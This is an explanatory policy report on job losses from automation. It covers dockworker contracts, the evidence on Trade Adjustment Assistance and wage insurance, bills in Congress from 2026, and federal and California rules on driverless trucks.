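Containers "sharply reduced work opportunities" on the West Coast, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974). In July 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers went on strike, mainly over job security and who would pack and unpack the containers. They stopped work for 134 days in total, in what was then the longest dock strike in American history.

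The settlement in February 1972 guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered workers and 18 hours' pay to B men. Employers limited their contribution to $5.2 million a year, or roughly $350 for each of the 15,000 workers. They also agreed to pay a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port, but a federal judge soon ruled the tax illegal.

Under the next contract, in 1973, the registered workforce could shrink only through normal departures, unless both sides agreed that circumstances were unusual. The contract covered 13,000 dockworkers. If that count is comparable with the earlier one, the workforce had shrunk by about 13 percent in 16 months.

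In 2002, West Coast employers agreed to retrain at least 400 clerks whose jobs were disappearing and guaranteed every unionized dockworker a job until retirement, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. Union membership would then fall as workers retired.

Full-time registered workers in the remaining dock jobs earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. That figure comes from the employers and leaves out casual workers. Still, it suggests that people who never got a dock job because of containers may have lost much more than young women who became typists instead of telephone operators.

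### The East Coast port contract

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association. The union went on strike for three days in October 2024 and broke off talks the next month over semi-automated equipment (Angell 2024, *Zero automation tolerance*). Nearly 99 percent of the members who voted approved the resulting contract (Fortune 2025). The contract runs until September 2030 and raises top pay from $39 to $63 an hour.

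USMX's *Master Contract*, the agreement between the union and the ports' employers, sets these limits on automation:

| Technology | Rule until September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| New cranes that stack containers in the yard | Remote operation allowed, with at least one operator per crane while ships and trucks are both being served |
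| Other new technology that affects jobs | Allowed after agreement on staffing and worker protections, or a ruling by an arbitrator |

The union can delay most new technology but can't veto it. An employer first negotiates with the local union for up to 120 days. If they don't agree, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The process could take about seven months, plus time for hearings. A terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day.

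These limits are a smaller change than they may seem. S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract already banned fully automated terminals. Semi-automated cranes can still spread, and they need fewer workers than conventional cranes even with an operator for each one, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its 116.

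East Coast dockworkers also receive a share of the income from containers. Employers pay three fees of $1 each, or $3 in total, on every ton of container cargo that union members don't pack or unpack. Two of the fees fund cash payments to workers, and the third helps to pay for health care. The first fee dates from 1960, the year of the West Coast agreement. Unlike the West Coast fund, which had a fixed size, these payments grow with container traffic.

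New hires started at $27 an hour in 2024, or 60 percent of the top rate of $45. By the last year of the contract, they will start at $30, or 48 percent of the top rate. They can reach the top rate after four years if they work at least 800 hours in each year.

### Which case trucking resembles

Long-haul truckers at the big truckload carriers are more like telephone operators, while less-than-truckload and parcel drivers, who have longer careers and stronger unions, are more like dockworkers.

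High turnover protects truckload drivers less than it seems to. Turnover among telephone operators was 40 percent a year, yet about 25 in 100 were still in the job after ten years, as were 40 in 100 of those over age 25. If every operator had been equally likely to leave, fewer than 1 in 100 would have remained. Many young women left quickly, while a smaller group made a career of the work and lost the most when machines replaced operators. The average exit rate for truckers also combines people who quit after a few months with others who stay for decades.

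Truckers' age puts them in a worse position than the telephone operators. More than two-thirds of operators in 1920 were 25 or younger, while the typical truck driver is middle-aged.

Truckers' one advantage over operators is time. A small city replaced most of its operators overnight, but carriers replace their trucks over several years, so they have more chance to cut jobs through turnover.

An agreement like the one on the West Coast docks would be hard to reach in most of trucking. The dockworkers' union could close ports along the whole coast, and employers bargained together, so a shipping company could not easily avoid the cost by using a cheaper port nearby. Few truckload drivers belong to a union. Less-than-truckload and parcel drivers could bargain for early retirement or a promise of no layoffs, but a company that agreed would have higher costs than non-union rivals using the same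 highways.

Even a generous agreement of this kind would not help the roughly 90,000 people a year who, in the federal model, eventually miss out on long-haul jobs. They may fare worse than the young women who became typists, because typists earned about as much as operators, while delivery driving pays about a quarter less than heavy-truck driving.

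## Federal aid for workers who lose their jobs

The West Coast dockworkers bargained for their guarantees, but most factory workers and truck drivers have no union and depend on what the government offers. No federal program exists specifically for workers whose jobs go to machines, and critics often say that the United States has no transition policy for automation. These workers can still use the general programs for people who lose jobs. Workers who lost jobs to foreign trade used to get much more through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), but that program has taken no new applicants since July 2022.

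### What a laid-off worker can get today

Unemployment insurance lasts up to 26 weeks in most states, according to the New York Times article *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman 2026). States typically pay about half of a worker's previous wage, up to a cap, so better-paid workers get back a smaller share. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive 2024) uses an average benefit of $5,031 a quarter, or about $387 a week. The workers in the study had earned an average of $11,908 a quarter, so that benefit would replace about 42 percent of their pay.

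Self-employed truckers generally can't get unemployment benefits, because a tax on employers funds them. Congress covered the self-employed during the pandemic, but that program ended in 2021. A driver who owns a truck and hauls for one carrier could lose all its work to driverless trucks and still owe payments on the truck.

*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, notes that unemployment benefits also stop when a person finds a job, even a much worse one, so they don't make up for lower pay.

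The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 funds local job centers, which help people look for work and can pay for training. It covers displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss, so a welder replaced by a robot can apply. But training is not guaranteed, because local boards decide how to spend a limited budget. Trainees also usually have to live on unemployment benefits, which may run out before a long course ends.

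The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. If no plant or department closes, the requirement applies only when at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs, or at least 50 if they make up a third or more of the staff there. The bracket factory in the earlier example could therefore dismiss 100 of its 400 workers without notice, unless it shut a whole department. A trucking company that cut 40 drivers at each of ten terminals would not normally have to give notice either.

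### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 and expanded it in 1974. The program aimed to help workers move to new jobs, compensate them, and reduce political pressure to block imports, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980). More than five million workers have used it since 1974, according to the fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2022).

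A plant's workers, union or employer petitioned the Department of Labor for aid, and investigators there decided whether imports or a move of production abroad had caused the layoffs. Workers at the plant's suppliers and customers could qualify too. The department approved about 61 percent of petitions, and each approval covered everyone the plant laid off over about three years.

Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, describe the benefits under the rules of 2002. TAA paid for up to two years of job training. After a worker's unemployment insurance ran out, the program continued weekly payments at the same rate:

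26 weeks of unemployment insurance + 26 weeks of basic payments + 52 weeks for people in training + 26 weeks for people who also needed remedial classes = 130 weeks

Participants could receive benefits for two and a half years, five times as long as with unemployment insurance alone. They could also get help with health insurance and the cost of moving for a job.

Workers who lost their jobs to robots did not qualify, because the law covered only layoffs caused by trade. Investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still needed considerable judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. If a plant bought robots because cheaper imports were taking its customers, both trade and automation had contributed to the layoffs, and the decision could depend on which investigator handled the case.

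The program was never large. In 2021 it spent $441 million on 21,286 people, or about $20,700 each. Even when it served about 200,000 workers a year after the 2008 recession, it cost less than $1 billion a year. Equitable Growth, a think tank, concluded in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) that the program failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. Schochet and his colleagues found that even among workers with an approved petition, only about half took part. In some states the share was under 30 percent.

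### How the program ended

The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Firms* describes how Congress usually renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) alongside laws that lowered tariffs. The last full authorization of TAA expired in June 2021. A more limited version lasted one more year, and on July 1, 2022, the Department of Labor had to stop deciding petitions. Layoffs since then have not qualified, even when imports caused them.

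The program still exists for workers it approved earlier. They keep a lifetime right to training, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, so any of the 1,200 workers who lost their jobs when a U.S. Steel plant closed in 2016 could still enroll. Funding fell from $466 million in 2023 to $29 million in 2024. It was $47 million in 2026, and the department has requested $28.8 million for 2027. Much of this money keeps state offices ready for workers who may never enroll. In 2025 the department distributed only $14.4 million to the states.

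### Whether the training helped

Schochet and his colleagues ran the largest evaluation for the Department of Labor. Everyone with an approved petition had a right to the benefits, so the researchers couldn't assign workers at random. Instead, they matched participants in 26 states who had lost their jobs in about 2005 and 2006 with ineligible laid-off factory workers in the same areas. They matched on age, previous pay, years in the old job, health and many other characteristics, and followed both groups for four years.

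| Outcome | TAA participants | Matched workers |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in education or training | 66% | 27% |
| Average time in education or training | 49 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Gained a credential or degree | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |
| Earnings in the fourth year | About $3,300 less | |

The matched workers could use only the general programs, and only about a quarter of them got any training. But the extra training hadn't left TAA participants better off by the fourth year. Only 37 percent of those who trained for an occupation were working in it. The share was above half for production jobs and for transportation and material moving, a group that includes truck driving. Automation could therefore reduce jobs in two of the fields where training more often led to work.

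Younger participants caught up with their matches by the middle of the third year. Older ones earned less throughout.

The Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013) used these results to calculate that the program's costs exceeded its benefits, both for participants and for everyone else. It added that the benefits could outweigh the costs if TAA had made free-trade laws even modestly easier to pass.

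*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) found a more favorable result in census records on about 300,000 workers over 20 years. The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved more than others. Similar groups of laid-off workers could therefore get different decisions depending only on who read their petitions.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a lenient investigator approves 70 percent of petitions and a strict one approves 50 percent. Workers whose petitions went to the lenient investigator earn an average of $10,000 more over the next ten years. The only difference between the groups is that 20 percentage points more of the first group got approval, so the effect of approval is:

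$10,000 ÷ 0.20 = $50,000 per worker

Hyman estimated that workers approved for the aid gained a net total of about $50,000 in earnings over ten years. They gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, so they must have gained about $60,000 afterward. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, approval made workers more likely to move away and to change industry.

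The yearly gain had vanished by the tenth year. It faded only in states with short training courses, so Hyman suspects that the courses taught skills that soon became outdated. Training cost about $10,000 a year and extended benefits about $15,000, or about $50,000 for someone who trained for two years. Hyman estimated a rate of return of between 0 and 9.1 percent, and considers this range a lower bound because not everyone with an approved petition used the benefits.

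### Why the two studies disagree

The way the 2012 evaluation chose participants probably made TAA look worse than it was. About 93 percent of participants received the extended payments, which began only when unemployment insurance ran out. Most had therefore been out of work for months, while the matched group included people who found a job within weeks.

When Schochet and his colleagues compared participants only with people who had also used up their unemployment insurance, they found that TAA raised employment at the end of the fourth year and made no difference to earnings. They considered this comparison too favorable to the program, since some participants may have stayed out of work because they knew more aid was coming. The true effect on fourth-year earnings is probably between zero and a loss of $3,300.

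Timing also hurt the participants. Many finished their courses during the recession that began in late 2007, while most of the workers they were matched with had gone back to work before it. Hyman's 20 years of records cover both good and bad economic times.

The evaluation's shorter follow-up may not fully explain why its results differ from Hyman's. On Hyman's figures, participants gained $60,000 over the eight years after a two-year course, an average of $7,500 a year, so they would probably have been ahead by the fourth year.

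Hyman's method measures the program's effect on workers in borderline cases, because lenient and strict investigators agree about the obvious ones. The effect might have been larger or smaller for workers from a plant that had clearly lost its market to imports.

Hyman's estimate is the better guide to TAA's effect on workers' earnings, since chance decided who was approved. The gains were temporary and about as large as the public cost of a two-year course, so they don't make the program a clear success. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* called the program "costly and ineffective" and urged Congress to let it expire, citing the 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones. Hyman's study makes the word "ineffective" harder to defend.

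### Wage insurance

TAA offered people aged 50 and over an alternative to retraining. Those who took a lower-paid job could get wage insurance, a temporary payment that covers part of the gap:

Yearly payment = ½ × (old pay − new pay)

The payments lasted up to two years and totaled at most $10,000. The new job could pay no more than $50,000. The table applies these rules to three workers. The driver's pay figures are the May 2025 medians for heavy-truck and delivery driving, and the machinist's old pay is the median for machinists and tool and die makers.

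| Worker | Old pay | New pay | Payments over two years | Pay still lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker (invented pay) | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Heavy-truck driver who moves to delivery driving | $58,640 | $43,950 | $10,000 | $19,380 |
| Machinist who takes a job at $51,000 | $59,620 | $51,000 | $0 | $17,240 |

The truck driver reaches the $10,000 limit after about 16 months. The machinist gets nothing because the new job pays slightly too much.

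Hyman and his colleagues used the age limit to measure the effect of wage insurance. People who lost their jobs just before turning 50 are much like those who lost them just after, except that only the older group was fully eligible. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the economists measured any change at that age among workers whose petitions the government had turned down, and subtracted it. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

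Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years, and the effect disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments, a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify. Nearly all of the gain came from going back to work sooner. Eligible workers' new jobs paid about the same as other people's, although some economists had worried that a subsidy for low pay would push people into bad jobs.

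Wage insurance appears to have paid for itself:

| Per eligible worker | Amount |
|---|---|
| Wage insurance payments | $2,970 |
| Administration | $149 |
| Savings on unemployment benefits and extra tax revenue | $10,818 |
| Net gain to the government | About $7,700 |

Averaged over all eligible workers, the payments were less than the $5,600 a typical recipient got, because many never claimed them. Just over half of the savings came from lower spending on unemployment benefits. Workers outside TAA can draw those benefits for only 26 weeks, so shortening their time out of work would save less. But if the effect on their earnings were as large, the extra taxes alone, roughly $5,000, would still cover the $3,119 cost.

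Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference between their old wages and lower wages in a new job. It may work differently in a national program than it did under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), where only a few thousand people a year received it. If a million could, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled, and employers might offer lower wages because the government would make up part of the loss. The TAA results also describe people near age 50, and a 30-year-old might do better to retrain than to take the first job available.

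Small changes in the rules matter too. Canada once tested a more generous version that covered 75 percent of the gap, but it had only modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks and many could not. The American program dropped a similar deadline in 2009. Over 30 percent of eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, found that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance is the better value because it costs far less.

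### Training for one industry, and Sweden's job security councils

Some newer training programs prepare people for jobs in one local industry, such as health care or computer support, after asking employers which skills they need. They usually screen applicants and help graduates find work. Randomized trials, including those of Project QUEST in San Antonio and WorkAdvance in several cities, found that the best of these programs raised earnings by more than 10 percent, largely by moving people into better-paid kinds of work. Other providers using a similar approach achieved little.

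These trials mostly enrolled people who had been earning low wages. A course that moves a cashier into a computer support job may not help a 55-year-old machinist who earned more than that job pays. The trials are therefore better evidence on how to help young people whom factories and trucking companies no longer hire.

Sweden relies more on fast, personal help. Its job security councils, which unions and employers run together, advise people who lose their jobs and pay for some training. Employers fund them with a small percentage of payroll under collective agreements. Help can start during the notice period, and it doesn't depend on whether automation, a recession or foreign competition caused the layoff. Since 2022 the state has also offered experienced workers up to 44 weeks of study at up to 80 percent of their pay, within a cap.

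Displaced workers in Sweden return to work faster than in most rich countries. No trial has shown how much of this is due to the councils, and Swedish employers and unions may be better at matching people with jobs. The model would also be hard to copy, because collective agreements cover nearly nine in ten Swedish workers but few American truckload drivers. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* proposes industry-wide bargaining, which could create a way to fund such councils.

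### Whether aid should depend on the cause of job loss

The original argument for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was that the government had chosen to open the country to imports, so it owed something to the people harmed by that choice. This argument applies less well to automation because companies decide whether to buy robots, although tax rules can encourage them to do so.

The political argument for trade aid applies better to automation. If aid made free trade easier to accept, it might do the same for robots and self-driving trucks. Workers with a good fallback would have less reason to strike over automation the way Hyundai's Korean workers did.

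Aid limited to one cause of job loss also costs less than aid for all displaced workers. Roughly 1.1 million long-serving workers were displaced each year between 2023 and 2025. If half of them had used a program that cost as much per person as TAA did in 2021, it would have cost about $11.4 billion a year. The same program for factory workers alone would have cost about $2.2 billion a year.

Extending Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to automation would require someone to establish that automation caused the job losses. Investigators struggled to link job losses to trade, and linking them to robots is harder, because a company can automate by not replacing people who leave or by laying workers off two years after the machines arrive. The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed such an extension, partly by having the Department of Labor keep a list of affected occupations. A list would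 make decisions quicker, but it would cover some welders whose plants had lost their customers and miss people in jobs that machines had only recently become able to do.

The aid helps less when decisions are slow. The Department of Labor reports that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) participants who started training soon after losing their jobs were more likely to finish it and find work. Equitable Growth lists speed among its principles for future programs.

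Covering everyone who loses a job would avoid these delays. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for stronger support after job loss "for any reason." Workers' losses are similar whatever ended the job, so there is little reason to treat them differently based on the cause. The stronger argument for a separate program is that Congress may be more willing to fund one.

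The main argument against expanding either kind of aid is that existing programs have often delivered little. Long benefits can also keep people out of work, as shown by the large gap in the first two years between TAA participants and the workers they were matched with, although much of that gap reflects time spent in class. Hyman notes that companies may also lay off more people once they know the government will look after them. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting to fears of job losses could waste money, while preparing too little could leave workers without support.

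These objections count more against long, general retraining than against wage insurance, which pays only when somebody takes a lower-paid job. Wage insurance costs little if the feared job losses never come, and spending on it would rise automatically if they did.

None of this would help people whom employers never hired, because someone who never had a job can't lose it.

### Proposals in Congress

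Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would help workers who lose jobs to AI or automation, and others would bring back TAA.

S. 1449, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would extend Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and deal with petitions left undecided since July 2021. Representative Linda Sánchez's larger bill would also cover agency and remote workers and add aid for whole communities, according to congress.wiki's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

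Senator Dick Durbin's *Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026* would fund training for people whom automation has displaced or is likely to displace, and add $40 million a year to federal grants for displaced workers (congress.wiki, 2026). At Trade Adjustment Assistance's cost per person, that would help about 1,900 people a year.

Two Republican and two Democratic senators proposed collecting better information first. Under their bill, companies that send WARN notices would have to say when AI was a substantial factor in a layoff and estimate the share of job losses it caused, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. The Department of Labor would also study a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program." The notices would provide some of the information on causes that federal surveys lack, but they would miss layoffs too small to require notice, and a company might not count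 an ordinary welding robot as AI. At a July 2026 hearing, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions so that figures from different sources could be compared, according to Senator Banks (2026).

Other bills would spend more broadly on training. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create a national board to support this training. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give employers a tax credit for training their own workers (Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan AI Workforce Training Act*, 2026). The credit could help a car maker turn welders into robot technicians, but it would not help people who have already lost their jobs.

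Senator Ron Wyden's October 2026 bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would change federal aid the most. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that it would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance and extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. A new allowance would cover gig workers and others outside the current system, which might include self-employed truckers. Workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrained.

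Only the extra weeks would therefore depend on the cause of the job loss, so a truck driver who couldn't prove that driverless trucks were responsible would still get the basic benefits. But the 52 weeks would rarely apply, because national unemployment has reached 8.5 percent only in severe recessions and the first months of the pandemic. Automation could displace many people in a few industries without pushing it that high.

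Senator Mark Kelly's proposed *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would have AI companies pay into a federal trust fund for workers, job seekers and communities. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, praised the bill. Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, said it would help people "just starting out" as well as those displaced in mid-career, so it could reach some of the people other aid misses.

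Robert Litan, an economist who has proposed wage insurance since the 1980s, published a plan for "transition insurance," with cost estimates, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The evidence for wage insurance is stronger than the evidence for longer training, but the main new benefit in Wyden's bill pays people while they retrain.

Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to pass without Republican support. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

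## Rules and retraining money for truck drivers

General aid for displaced workers makes no special provision for truckers. Governments have also considered two policies specifically for truckers: slowing the adoption of driverless trucks, usually by requiring a person on board, and paying for drivers to retrain. By December 2026, federal agencies had studied the problem and a House committee had approved small training grants, but no driver had received any money. California, where the dispute over requiring human drivers has gone furthest, had begun to allow driverless trucks.

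### What the federal government did after 2019

When GAO studied self-driving trucks in 2019, it expected widespread use to be years or decades away, which would give the government time to prepare. It recommended that the Departments of Transportation and Labor keep meeting with developers, trucking companies, drivers' groups and training schools. It also recommended that Transportation work out whether the rules on licenses and working hours would need to change, and that Labor share what it learned about the effects on jobs.

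GAO now lists all four recommendations as "Closed – Implemented," mainly because of these actions:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Labor took part in an event about automated trucking and jobs |
| January 2021 | Transportation published a report to Congress on the possible effects on workers, with help from Labor and two other departments |
| February 2022 | The two departments signed a memorandum promising to cooperate |
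| May 2023 | Transportation took part in a conference on the future of the workforce |

None of this gave drivers money, training or a right to either. GAO had recommended meetings and analysis, not benefits, and the departments did roughly what it asked. But the analysis didn't keep up with the technology, as Transportation Department researchers acknowledged in October 2025.

Aurora began carrying driverless freight three years after the two departments signed their memorandum. Truckers who lost work to those trucks could use only programs that predated GAO's advice.

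### The national safety standard in the BUILD America 250 Act

The BUILD America 250 Act would create the first federal framework for regulating driverless trucks. The truck provisions are a small part of the bill, which would spend $580 billion over five years, mostly on roads, bridges and transit. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the bill 62 to 2 on May 22, 2026 (Peters, Fischer and Little 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite the source's title, only the committee had voted.

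The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national safety standard for automated trucks and buses. The standard would require each manufacturer to write a "safety case," a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Most vehicle standards set a measurable requirement instead, such as a maximum stopping distance. According to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the safety case would have to describe the hardware and software, the conditions the truck can handle, the engineering methods and the protection against hackers. The manufacturer would then certify its own truck.

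A safety case is a practical answer to a statistical problem. Suppose that trucks with human drivers are involved in about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the recent national rate. Aurora had driven 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026, and human drivers would have had 0.007 fatal crashes over that distance. A perfect record therefore shows almost nothing about fatal crashes. To be 95 percent confident that the software was better than people, Aurora would need about 176 million miles without a fatal crash:

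3 ÷ (1.7 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 176 million miles

A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 225,000 miles a year, would take almost four years to cover that distance. Regulators who want evidence sooner have to rely on less serious crashes, simulations and the manufacturer's engineering. Sidley points out that it isn't clear how they would judge whether a safety case was good enough.

Manufacturers would also take on the legal duties of a driver while their software is driving. This would give them a reason to be careful, because they could be liable for a crash just as a careless trucker could.

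School buses, trucks carrying hazardous materials, and trucks that need someone in the driver's seat ready to take over would still have to carry a person. Sidley questions the rule for school buses and hazardous materials, since a manufacturer would already have had to show that its vehicle was as safe as one with a human driver. One reply is that someone still has to look after the children on a school bus and keep people away after a chemical spill. The exception would cover only a small share of trucking jobs.

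### Remote staff

The bill would require the remote workers who help driverless trucks to hold a commercial license. Both they and the trucks' dispatchers would have to be in the United States. This would stop companies from moving the work to a cheaper country and protect a few jobs for people who already have truckers' licenses.

Time spent monitoring a truck would count as driving time. This would mostly prevent very long shifts, because remote staff on a normal 40-hour week would be well under the 60-hour weekly limit.

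The number of trucks each person may oversee matters far more. The bill sets no limit, but a committee that includes labor and industry representatives would advise the department on how many trucks one person could oversee without reducing public safety. The table shows the effect of several possible limits on a fleet of 200 trucks, assuming that each remote worker costs as much as a driver on median pay ($73,300 a year with benefits) and that the company staffs every post around the clock.

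| Most trucks per remote worker | Remote jobs for 200 trucks | Remote staff cost per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 840 | $1.37 |
| 5 | 168 | $0.27 |
| 10 | 84 | $0.14 |
| 30 | 28 | $0.05 |

If each remote worker handled only one truck, remote staff alone would cost more than the $0.85 a mile that Aurora hopes to charge, so no company could make money. At five trucks per worker, staff would cost almost a third of that price. At 30, they would hardly affect the price, but there would be few jobs for former drivers. The limit on trucks per worker, set in a later regulation, could therefore affect truckers more than anything in the bill itself. But the committee would have to justify any limit on safety grounds, so it could not openly choose a low one to save jobs.

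### What would happen to state laws requiring a driver

Federal safety rules don't require a truck to have a human driver, under an interpretation adopted in 2018 by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies. States can add their own rules, and 35 of them allow some testing or use of automated trucks, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), from the office of Congressman Vince Fong, a California Republican. The provisions in the title are based on a bill Fong wrote, and his office describes them as "a federal framework over state laws requiring human drivers."

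The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary of the bill, *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*, describes only an amendment that extends an existing Department of Transportation power to automated trucks. The department can already override a state truck-safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal rules, or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce.

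A state law requiring a driver would therefore stay in force until the federal agency held a proceeding and decided to override it. Developers couldn't use this provision to challenge the law in court. The agency has rarely used the power. In 2018 it overrode California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truckers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision because judges then generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges no longer defer in this way, so a decision to override a human-driver law would be harder to defend. But an agency that favors driverless trucks could still try, and the state would have to fight it in court.

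### The retraining grants

The bill would also create grants for the trucking workforce from 2027 to 2031. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) gives the amount as $27.5 million for the first year, with more in later years. The money is tiny compared with the size of the occupation:

| If the first year's $27.5 million went to | Amount per person |
|---|---|
| All 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers | $12.50 |
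| The 294,000 drivers in Viscelli's estimate of jobs at risk | $94 |
| The 11,000 drivers laid off in the worst year of the federal model | $2,500 |

The first two rows make the program look worse than it is, since most drivers would not need retraining in any one year. But even in the last row, the grant would pay for only three months of training at the $10,000 a year that courses cost under Trade Adjustment Assistance. Training all 11,000 people for a full year would cost $110 million, four times the first year's budget. Displaced drivers would also share the money with mechanics and other workers, and the committee's summary doesn't mention any income support for trainees.

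Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking* describes the grants as training to operate and maintain automated trucks. Maintenance may be a good choice for some truckers, but remote work could absorb very few of them. At $10,000 each, the first year's money would train 2,750 people. A fleet of 200 trucks would need only 28 to 168 remote staff if each looked after five to 30 trucks. Evidence on retraining after trade-related layoffs also suggests that many trainees would never work in the field they trained for.

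The same bill would help people become truckers by renewing grants for driver training and extending until September 2031 an apprenticeship program that lets people under 21 drive trucks across state lines. This makes sense while the occupation has more than 240,000 openings a year. But if driverless trucks spread quickly, the government will have paid to train some people for a shrinking occupation and will then have to pay to retrain them.

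Other provisions would help truckers sooner, whatever happens with automation. One would have the department ban predatory lease-purchase agreements, in which a driver leases a truck from a trucking company hoping to own it eventually, and can end up in debt. Another would guarantee truckers access to restrooms where they load and unload.

### Whether the bill passed

Congress did not pass the BUILD America 250 Act before the old transportation law expired on September 30, 2026. Instead, it extended existing programs until December 11, according to *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026), an update from APTA, the public transit industry's association. Transportation groups were still lobbying over the next extension on December 2, according to *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding* (Wood, 2026).

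The full House never debated the bill. In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written for a transportation advocacy group that opposes the bill, Davis (2026) thinks a vote is unlikely in the few working days before the new Congress begins in January. Without one, the bill would lapse. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee next year, wants to use it as the starting point for a new bill, but as many as a third of the committee's seats could change hands.

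The truck provisions had support from both parties, so Congress may well take them up again. If it passed them in mid-2027, the department would have another year to set up the grants, and the safety standard might not be ready until 2029. Aurora expects to have driverless trucks on many more routes long before then.

### California's vetoes, rules and lawsuit

California came closest to requiring a driver, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. He argued in 2023 that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had enough authority to regulate them.

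At the time the department did not allow companies to test trucks that heavy on public roads. New rules changed this in April 2026. Kodiak received the first permit in August (Herger, *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*, 2026), and Lockridge lists Aurora among the first companies to get approval. Companies can also apply to put trucks into regular use (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026).

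The Teamsters, the union that represents many truckers, had pushed for the vetoed bills. On August 5 its California branch sued. The branch says the department "circumvented laws" when it made the rules, and presents the case as one about public safety (Teamsters California, 2026). DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports that the suit names several state agencies and could become a problem for the next governor, who takes office in January 2027. That governor could also change the rules without waiting for a court ruling.

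News outlets report different figures for how many jobs the Teamsters say are at stake. Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives 200,000, while *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives about 400,000.

Both figures are too high for a forecast of layoffs and look more like rough counts of everyone who drives a truck in California. The state has about 12 percent of the country's population. If it has the same share of truckers, it has around 264,000 heavy-truck drivers, or 396,000 truck drivers including those who drive light trucks. Gittleman and Monaco's upper bound on long-haul job losses in the whole country was about 400,000.

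### Whether the law should require a driver

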